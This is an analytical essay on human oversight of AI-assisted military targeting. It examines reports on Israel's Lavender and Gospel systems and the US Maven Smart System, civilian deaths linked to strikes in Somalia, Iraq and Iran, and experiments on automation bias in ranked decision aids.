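In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

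A longer IDF statement (2024, since updated) sets out the required procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, and each strike requires its own assessment of the expected harm to civilians. Analysts may not rely on Lavender alone to identify someone as a target.

Both statements mainly describe rules, and neither includes figures for review times or errors. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the reported 20-second checks. He thinks the two accounts can be reconciled because the military is describing the tools' purpose and how the process should work, while the officers are describing what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war.

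His explanation accounts well for the checks but less well for the software. A database that only cross-references sources would not rate people, whereas the Unit 8200 presentation described a machine that detects people by their likeness to known militants. The presentation didn't name Lavender, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes the official description hard to accept as complete.

For the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, Dwoskin (2024) drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, many of them anonymous. Three of those interviewed confirmed that Lavender scores people. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. Vetting one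 recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use this reporting to argue that the early account of decisions made in seconds is likely incorrect. This is a good reason not to treat 20 seconds as the norm, because even the shortest time in the range is nine times as long.

But The Washington Post also reported that the army relaxed the rules. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate it. Two people said the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This matches what B. told Abraham, and such a check could take less than three minutes. The reporting is therefore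 better evidence that practice varied than that the 20-second checks never happened.

The range of times also doesn't show how long a typical review took, and an average would be much more informative. If 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time and did nothing but vet names, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people in less than a day. At five hours each, they would have needed 77 days.

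### What each source could know

B. knew how he worked and what his superiors asked of him, but he was less well placed to know about other units. The Washington Post's sources could describe a wider range of practice. B.'s candour about his own part in the killing makes invention less likely, though officers in his position may also want to shift blame to a machine or to their commanders. Most of the people who spoke to either outlet are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether some spoke to both. This makes the agreement on the male check weaker confirmation than it looks.

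None of these officers could say how often the approvals were wrong, and without that feedback neither they nor the software could learn from mistakes. Abraham's sources said the army stopped its usual post-strike checks for junior targets to save time, so they often didn't know whether the intended man had died, let alone how many civilians had. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

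The military controls the system's records, so it is in the best position to know what happened, but it also has the strongest interest in showing that its conduct was lawful. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

Work published in 2025 has not settled the facts about Lavender. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, still relies on investigative reports from 2023 and 2024 to describe what Lavender and the Gospel do. Wolf calls the factual basis of the +972 account debated and uses Lavender as an illustration, without implying that the army used it as reported.

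### Deference, orders, pressure and permitted harm

B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". That sounds like automation bias, but an officer might approve a name in 20 seconds for several other reasons.

The officers certainly showed some deference to the system. B. said it had proven itself, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may even have been right about the soldier. But this deference isn't clearly automation bias, because the officers said they knew about the 10 per cent error rate and went ahead anyway. Their estimate of the system's reliability could have been accurate even if killing people on that basis was indefensible.

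Abraham's sources said the army instructed them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, with no requirement to check it against raw intelligence. Officers who followed that instruction would have approved the same men whether or not they trusted Lavender.

Officers also faced pressure for more targets, and B. said people shouted at them to bring more. According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the Gospel produced 100 a day, 730 times the old rate. When targets arrive that quickly, human review becomes the slow step, and commanders who want more strikes have a reason to shorten it. The commander of Unit 8200 had complained in his book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

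People could respond to pressure without a direct order. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision for someone at his level.

Policy set the limits on civilian deaths. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Previously it had allowed none for low-ranking targets. The military denies approving strikes by category in this way. If the officers are right, many of the deaths would have happened even with better checking, because an officer could correctly confirm that a target was a militant and still approve a strike that killed the target's whole family. B. said that when the limit dropped to five for a time, with no change to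 the software, attacks became really difficult because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was at home.

The different treatment of senior commanders also suggests that the brief checks reflected policy. One officer who defended the use of Lavender said verification was worth an analyst's time only if the target was a senior commander. So officers could still question intelligence when the army thought a target merited the effort. The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer senior commanders and the army already knew more about them.

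Legal and military experts who spoke to +972 Magazine for a follow-up article attributed the destruction in Gaza to concerted human decisions, and the officers' accounts largely support this view. But the software still mattered, even if it biased nobody, because the army would have found it very hard to extend the practice of targeting people at home to tens of thousands of people without automation. In earlier wars, officers needed a long investigation to approve killing one person at home, and the list of such targets held only a few dozen names.

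An exercise could test whether officers approve targets quickly because they defer to the system or because of their orders. They would review the same names, with the same planted errors and as much time as they wanted. Half would be told to check only that each target was male, and half to verify each target from the raw intelligence. If the second group caught most of the errors, the instructions would be the main cause of the quick approvals. If it missed most of them despite clear evidence in the files, deference would be the more likely cause. Repeating the exercise with a daily quota of targets would show how many more errors officers miss under pressure.

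## The Maven Smart System: from faster targeting to the 2026 Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and managing attacks on them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military intelligence. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system now has roughly 80,000 users.

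Lavender's reviewers checked one name at a time, whereas Maven reportedly ranked hundreds of possible targets before the 2026 war with Iran. That makes Maven the closest known wartime case to the one Sharkey had in mind. Officials have said a lot about Maven's speed but very little about how people use its lists.

### What a user sees

The main screen is a map that combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other intelligence. Analysts used to consult these sources on separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the programme, *Project Maven*.

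In the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user can go from a detection to a strike without leaving the screen. The steps are roughly these:

1. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target.
2. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
3. A user selects one of the detected targets.
4. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
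5. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The system also manages target files and supports longer-term planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Each of these slow transfers also gave someone a chance to notice a mistake, though it isn't clear how often anyone did.

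In late 2024 the system gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. Defense One (2026) cautions against describing the whole system as Claude, since the chatbot is only one part of it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of the model. The designation requires military suppliers to remove Claude, but Anthropic is challenging it in court. A replacement model might rank the same targets differently.

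### Ranking weapons and ranking targets

The fourth step ranks weapons. Suppose the duty officer in the rocket case has already chosen the truck in the orchard. Maven might then list a drone that could fire in two minutes, followed by an artillery battery that needs three. An officer who took the first entry without thinking might waste fuel or use a bigger warhead than necessary, but would already have chosen between the crane and the launcher.

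A weapons list can still put civilians at risk. If it ranked aircraft only by time, distance and fuel, it would put the fastest one first even when a slower one carried a smaller bomb that would spare a nearby clinic. But Sharkey's warning is about choosing what to attack, which a weapons list doesn't affect.

The main evidence that Maven also ranks targets is a Washington Post report from early March 2026. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints its opening, in which three people familiar with the system say it was helping to prioritise targets in real time. Two of them told the Post that, as the military planned for a possible attack on Iran, Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and prioritised them by importance. The Arms Control Association similarly writes that commanders can rank a target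 list by strategic importance.

Some later accounts go beyond what the Post reported. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the key sentence correctly but concludes that the system selected and sorted 1,000 targets for the first week. The Post's sources described hundreds of suggestions during planning. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that is a separate count, and nobody has shown how many of those targets the system had suggested. The sources also didn't explain how the list looked on screen or whether commanders followed its order.

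Such a ranking, like the traditional joint list, orders targets by importance, so it can put a doubtful target first. Suppose planners value a senior commander's house at 10 points and a radar station at 4, and analysts are 50 per cent sure of the house and 95 per cent sure of the radar. The house ranks first by importance alone, and still ranks first if the software multiplies value by certainty (5 points against 3.8), even though it is ten times as likely as the radar to be a mistake.

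An officer who assumes the first entry is the safest choice would therefore have it backwards. It isn't public how Maven calculates importance or whether users also see a separate measure of certainty.

### Claims about speed

A much-quoted claim about Maven's speed comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. CSIS quotes an assessment which found that this cell could match the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports in its investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said the small team had exceeded the older cell's performance.

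If those 2,000 people mainly collected data, software could have replaced most of them without any loss of scrutiny, but a cut to 20 might still have been too large. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven's daily work, recalled that before such technology his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that ratio held in the 2003 cell, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. A cell of 20 that collected no data would do only a third as much. This is only an illustration, because Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection and he wasn't describing this cell.

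CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That may be true, but CSIS gives no error rates to support it. Matching the 2003 cell's output would not show that the 20 people's analysis was as good unless they also let through no more wrong targets than the cell did.

US forces had struck 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Vision of Humanity, citing CENTCOM, puts the total at more than 13,000 by 9 April.

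| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours, from 28 February | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next ten or eleven days, to 11 March | 4,500 | 410 to 450 |
| 11 March to 9 April | 7,500 | about 260 |

After the first day, the average for the whole period was about 310 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate. Bloomberg Government's figure of more than 2,000 in about the first week is hard to reconcile with the other counts, because the military would have had to hit some 3,500 more in the next five days. The figure was probably a few days old. Counts of strikes also differ from counts of targets. An Israeli official told the Post that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, nearly two per target.

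Officials have made much larger, conflicting claims about what Maven can handle. Whitworth said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would be 24,000 a day. NGA officials told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets US forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary of a WIRED extract from her book.

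Part of the gap arises because Whitworth was counting decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target, whereas the other officials were counting targets hit. Both figures could be right if about one decision in five led to a strike and the system ran at full speed all day. But US forces had both kinds of AI on the first day of the Iran war and hit 1,000 targets. The 5,000 figure therefore looks like an estimate of what the software could support with enough aircraft, missiles and targets.

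Even the first day's total of 1,000 may be due less to AI than it seems. CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), said the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She also noted that CENTCOM credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds. A planned opening attack is also a poor test of targeting speed, because the attacker chooses when it begins and can build up forces and target files beforehand.

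### Strike tempo and review time

If 20 people had spent that entire first day reviewing its targets, they would have had about 29 person-minutes for each. The actual staffing isn't public, and the Post's report suggests that planners had many of the targets before the war began. A building they added to the list in January could have had many hours of review before a missile hit it on 28 February.

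A single person could also have approved the whole list in a day. Manson saw the system demonstrated at the 18th Airborne Corps, and in her 2024 Bloomberg article a targeting officer estimated that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. He described agreeing with the software's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." At 80 an hour, each target takes 45 seconds, down from two minutes, and 1,000 targets take twelve and a half hours. The opening day's total is compatible with reviews lasting anywhere from less than a minute to days.

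The officer's remark sounds like an example of the tendency Sharkey described, but whether it is depends on what he was accepting. Forty-five seconds might be plenty to confirm that the object in a yellow box was a tank, but it would be far too short to agree that an attack was lawful and worth the harm to people nearby, unless somebody else had already considered those questions. He may also have been right every time. To judge his review, we would need to know how often he clicked "accept" when the software was wrong.

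The pace after the opening day may be more revealing, because crews can prepare attacks on fixed sites long in advance, while mobile launchers appear during the fighting and soon drive off. If mobile launchers made up more of the list in late March, some reviews could have been shorter at 260 targets a day than at 1,000. There is no public breakdown of the targets that would confirm this.

The US military maintains that humans make every final decision, and Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a defence market analysis, likewise reports that people selected all the targets. But witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not guarantee human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Both positions can be true, because a person can make every final decision and still accept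 a crane as a target as readily as a launcher. Neither the military's assurance nor the testimony shows how often that happens.

### The school in Minab

During the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The attack increased suspicion of AI targeting. A Pentagon logistics programmer quoted in one press report said the department had built a Claude-based system into many core operational decisions, but the programmer was describing general use and didn't link the system to this strike.

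The Arms Control Association reports that the inquiry into the strike pointed to outdated maps, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Officials have an interest in protecting a system they rely on, so their opinion doesn't rule out a role for AI, though nobody has publicly established one.

Out-of-date information can affect a strike in several ways. An analyst might have put the site on a target list years earlier, and later staff might have copied the entry without checking it. Or software might have used the same outdated map and proposed the site again. The second case would involve AI, but the original error would still be in the data. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know when the entry was created, who validated it, and how recent each reviewer's images were.

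Haste hasn't been established as the cause either. A reviewer with a whole afternoon would still have approved the site if the only map in the file showed a military building. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to get a recent satellite image or ask who was currently using the building. The long preparation makes the opening day's pace less alarming, but it also gives files time to go out of date. Maven combines live feeds with stored records, so it might be able to warn users when the two disagree, but there is no public evidence that it did so here or had been set up to.

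### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival is about Somalia. The Pentagon first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia and began using them there, at Baledogle airbase, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the programme chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

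Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, used the group's records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
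| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

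The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven before Maven's arrival (about 9 of 64) to one in five after it (about 31 of 153), but the rise could be due to chance. With samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Other changes at around the same time could each have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then the head of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more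 use of private contractors. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either the policy change or the software.

The analysts in Somalia also may not have used Maven much at first. Manson said the early algorithms judged each video frame separately, so their boxes flickered on and off, and they marked far too many objects. The analysts disliked the algorithms and quickly stopped using them, and started again only after the programme sent someone to work beside them. Later an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, and some sceptics changed their minds. The two years "after Maven" therefore include a period of unknown length when the software was available but nobody relied on it.

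Shabibi acknowledges these problems. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI, and he considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. His narrower claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates say. The data support this claim, but they don't support the claim that Maven caused the deaths. It could have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its aims. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, or compare Somalia with a country where the rules also changed but Maven wasn't used.

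The early version also marked objects on video and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't rank them, so the analysis can't show how people treat a ranked list. Manson describes something closer to algorithm aversion, or perhaps reasonable distrust of a poor tool.

In 2019, during the raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection didn't establish who was in the vehicle, and the commander had to make that judgement in the middle of the raid.

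### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on one of its bases in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

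The military took more than a year to settle on an account of the casualties. It first concluded that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's copy of The Independent's report on the case. In July 2025 the military confirmed one death. Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi and obtained a January 2025 condolence letter to his brother, which didn't mention how the strike had come about.

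When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a CENTCOM spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson also said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. If that is right, the investigation's finding means very little, because investigators can't find evidence that nobody recorded. Airwars adds that in the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed, investigators had never examined the technology used to choose the target.

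Airwars presents al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian whom the US military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike. The military has admitted only the death, since CENTCOM doesn't accept that AI was involved. Even if Maven picked out the car, it may have done so correctly. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the mistake could have been in the estimate of who was nearby, the choice of weapon or the timing.

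CENTCOM's second answer matters beyond this case because a force that can't tell which strikes began with a machine's proposal can't work out how often its reviewers accept wrong proposals. To work that out, it would need to record, for each strike, whether software had proposed the target, where the target stood on any list, how long the reviewer had the file open and whether the reviewer looked at anything else. In 2025 Whitworth said the NGA was using AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label came too late for the al-Rawi strike, and it will help later investigators only if it stays with the target through to the record of the attack.

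## Simulated missile and command tasks: full lists against single recommendations

Experimenters decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure how often people accept a wrong proposal, which CENTCOM can't do. Two experiments on simulated military tasks come close to Sharkey's ranked list. In both, though, people matched missiles or units to known targets and didn't have to identify a target first, such as by working out whether a truck was a launcher or a crane.

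### Redirecting a Tomahawk

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. If a new target appeared during a strike, the controller would have to choose which missile to divert, possibly from as many as 128. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend a missile.

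Sixty-four University of Virginia undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half, and then each made two decisions on paper. Six others were excluded because they failed a quiz. The sheet had a grid with missiles down the side and targets across the top. Where a missile could still reach another target, the grid gave the time left to redirect it.

In one of the two trials, the sheet also had a circle beside each of the three missiles that could reach the new target, black for the best fit and white for a poor fit. The students could therefore see all the options and how the software ranked them. The rows in the paper's sample grid are ordered by missile designation, so the best fit isn't necessarily at the top. Any influence on the students therefore probably came from the shading rather than a missile's position in the list.

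For half the students, the software's first choice was wrong because of intelligence that its algorithm couldn't take into account. The results were as follows:

- Students decided significantly faster with the circles, whether the advice was right or wrong.
- The circles made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.222).
- Students who received wrong advice made more mistakes than those who received right advice (p = 0.024).

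The last result looks like automation bias, but the students with wrong advice also had a harder problem. They had to notice an extra piece of intelligence and work out what it implied, and some might have failed even without the advice. To measure the harm done by the advice, we would need to know how students did on the same problem unaided, which Cummings and Guerlain don't report. Their statistical test is also meant for paired answers, such as two from the same person, but different students received the right and wrong advice. They acknowledge that the test doesn't establish cause and effect.

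Sharkey cites Cummings's missile research against single recommendations, but a display with three ranked candidates bears more directly on his worry about ranked lists.

After the experiment, Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype would find the missiles able to reach a target without recommending which to use. Having software filter the options and a controller choose among them suits missiles better than it would suit targets. Software can exclude a missile that lacks the fuel to reach the target, since no controller would want to choose it. But excluding a truck because it doesn't look like a launcher takes judgement and risks Talbert's triage trap.

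The experiment also can't show how time pressure affects decisions, because Cummings and Guerlain report no time limit and didn't compare hurried with unhurried decisions. Fellow students timed each decision with a stopwatch, which may have made people hurry. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues varied the time pressure on people planning simulated missile strikes. They expected hurried planners to rely more on automation. The planners did use it significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies didn't change significantly. This only partly supports Sharkey, because people can use software more often without becoming worse at spotting its mistakes.

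### From showing information to recommending an action

In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment that compared four kinds of aid. Eighteen people decided which of their own units should engage which enemy unit in a command-and-control simulation. One aid only organised the information they needed. The other three gave advice, listing all possible pairings, the top three or only the best one. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

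When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When aids that were 80 per cent reliable were wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the three kinds of advice than with the information aid. At 60 per cent reliability, wrong information and wrong advice both reduced accuracy.

Showing participants all the options didn't protect them from bad advice, which counts against the idea that a list is safe because it keeps the alternatives in view. But the experiment had only eighteen participants, so it could easily have missed a difference in risk between a full list and a single recommendation. They all worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped.

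A wrong recommendation may do more damage than wrong information because it replaces more of the person's own work. Suppose a duty officer is choosing between an orchard and a depot, and an information aid mislabels a crane in the orchard as a launch rail. The officer still has to compare the two sites, and may notice that only the depot has a radar trace. If the software instead recommends striking the orchard, the officer has an answer before comparing them.

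Pilots showed a similar pattern in an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on dealing with ice that forms in flight, which Cummings and Guerlain describe. Pilots who received advice did better than those without an aid when the advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. The Tomahawk experiment had no unaided group for comparison. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that displays present information without advice unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

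In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance but worsened it when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

A ranked target list could serve as either information or advice, because an officer with one strike to order may take a ranking meant as information for a recommendation. Researchers are still studying how the level and reliability of automation affect people, for instance in *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025).

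### When a better aid is harder to correct

People have good reason to check a reliable aid less often, as B.'s colleagues did with Lavender, but they then risk missing more of the mistakes it still makes.

The 2007 experiment gives this idea some support, because advice did more harm than information at 80 per cent reliability. But that is a comparison between kinds of aid, and it doesn't directly show that people caught a smaller share of wrong recommendations at 80 per cent reliability than at 60.

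Even if they did, the better aid could still lead to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose officers decide correctly in 80 per cent of cases when they work alone. With software they do as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Software right 60% of the time | Software right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer correct when the software is right | 95% | 95% |
| Officer correct when the software is wrong | 50% | 30% |
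| Officer correct overall | 77% | 88.5% |
| Software mistakes that get past the officer, per 100 cases | 20 | 7 |

Officers miss 70 per cent of the better software's mistakes, compared with 50 per cent of the less reliable software's. But the better software makes so many fewer mistakes that the number they miss falls from 20 to 7. Officers using the less reliable software do slightly worse than they would have done alone.

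An army with these results should prefer the better software, but it should not treat the officers' approval as a strong second safeguard, because they catch fewer than a third of the remaining errors. The overall figure also counts every mistake equally. If the few errors that get through are mostly strikes on homes, and the errors the better software prevents are mostly missed launchers, that software might not be preferable.

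### Pilots who saw the computer's route first

Thirty airline pilots took part in an earlier experiment on planning with machine suggestions. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked them to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of the software, with ten pilots per version:

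- **Sketching:** the pilot drew routes, and the computer calculated their fuel use and arrival times.
- **On request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer proposed a route at once, and the pilot could also use the other tools.

Two of the four cases show the effect of suggestions most clearly. In one, a solid line of storms blocked the route, and the computer's suggestion was reasonable. In the other, storms were scattered across a wide area, and the computer suggested a poor eastern route between two severe storms. It had treated the forecast as certain, although the storms could easily have merged.

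| Pilots, out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line of storms: explored routes on both sides in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Line of storms: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Scattered storms: explored more than one direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Scattered storms: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Pilots who could get a suggestion explored less when they faced the line of storms. Those who sketched had to plan one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the route turned close to the storm. Many then asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots who could get a suggestion looked at the suggested route on the national map and decided it was fine.

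The scattered storms are harder to explain this way. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, yet four still accepted the bad route. Several of them worked out a western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end. They noticed no other plausible route, so they went back to the computer's proposal without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

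The pilots did not accept the recommendation blindly. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because it doesn't show how the display changed the pilots' thinking. An officer working from a target list might similarly open the depot file, find one weakness in the evidence and return to the orchard without opening the orchard's file. An army that records whether officers look at other entries would wrongly count this as careful review.

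Haste isn't an obvious explanation either, because the session lasted three hours and training took about half of it, which left roughly 22 minutes per case. Giving people more time, as Sharkey proposes, might therefore not be enough if they spend it criticising the alternatives without questioning the first proposal.

Layton and colleagues write of a design able to "induce" 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan, but this was four pilots out of ten, and one out of ten chose it without any suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least as large would arise about 30 per cent of the time even if the suggestion had no effect (Fisher's exact test). The evidence that suggestions changed the pilots' choices is much stronger for the line of storms (p < 0.004), where the computer's route was a good one.

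Pilots without suggestions also made avoidable mistakes. In another case, four of the ten who sketched went south into headwinds, while everyone in the automatic group went north. The southern route used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of those who sketched hadn't looked at the wind map. One pilot facing the scattered storms drew a detour that used 24 per cent more fuel than the better western route.

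Layton and colleagues therefore suggest that the computer could still help by offering the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to compare them. For the rocket launchers, that might mean showing the orchard and depot files side by side, unranked. But the researchers warn that people may fixate on the options the computer offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

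### Experience and accountability

The Tomahawk experiment tested undergraduates who had never directed a missile, so it is a poor guide to how trained officers would behave. The students had little chance to develop habits that might catch errors, and they circled answers on paper with no lives at stake. But their inexperience could have made them either more trusting or more cautious than officers, and the experiment can't show which.

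Professional experience doesn't reliably solve the problem. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and how much or what kind of flying experience they had, although thirty people are too few to rule one out. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, similarly concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Soldiers and cadets have also taken part in more recent experiments on military AI.

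Holding people accountable may help more. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong automated directions even though they could have checked them. A year later, the same psychologists reported that people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both omission and commission and performed better overall.

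Cummings fears that weapons software can create a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Her example is a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. The fear is reasonable, but her essay reports no experiment that tests it. A study in which students choose a missile on paper would be a weak test, because their choices cause little harm.

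She also suggests having as few people as possible make each decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. This conflicts with Talbert's proposal for a separate authorising officer. An army could meet both concerns by making each person responsible for a separate question. One officer might have to justify the claim that the truck is a launcher, and another the estimate of who is nearby.

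## Web search experiments that changed the order of results

None of the experiments with missiles, units or flight routes moved the same option up and down a list, so they can't isolate the effect of position. Web search allows a cleaner test because an experimenter can show the same link, with the same title and extract, first to one person and tenth to another. If people choose it more often when it is first, its content can't be the reason. Google also shows no scores beside its links, so there is no number to anchor people's choices, as the 0.91 beside the orchard truck might.

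### Reversing Google's results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eyes of college students as they searched for answers to ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is (*In Google we trust*, 2007). The students typed their own queries, and a program between them and Google controlled the order of the results. One group saw Google's normal order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. When the experimenters asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

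Pan and colleagues concluded that the students strongly favoured higher links even when the extracts were less relevant. When the ordering was worse, students examined the results more closely but still succeeded less often. The experiment was small. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), which apparently describes the same sessions, reports usable eye recordings from only 16 students, six in the normal group and five in each of the others.

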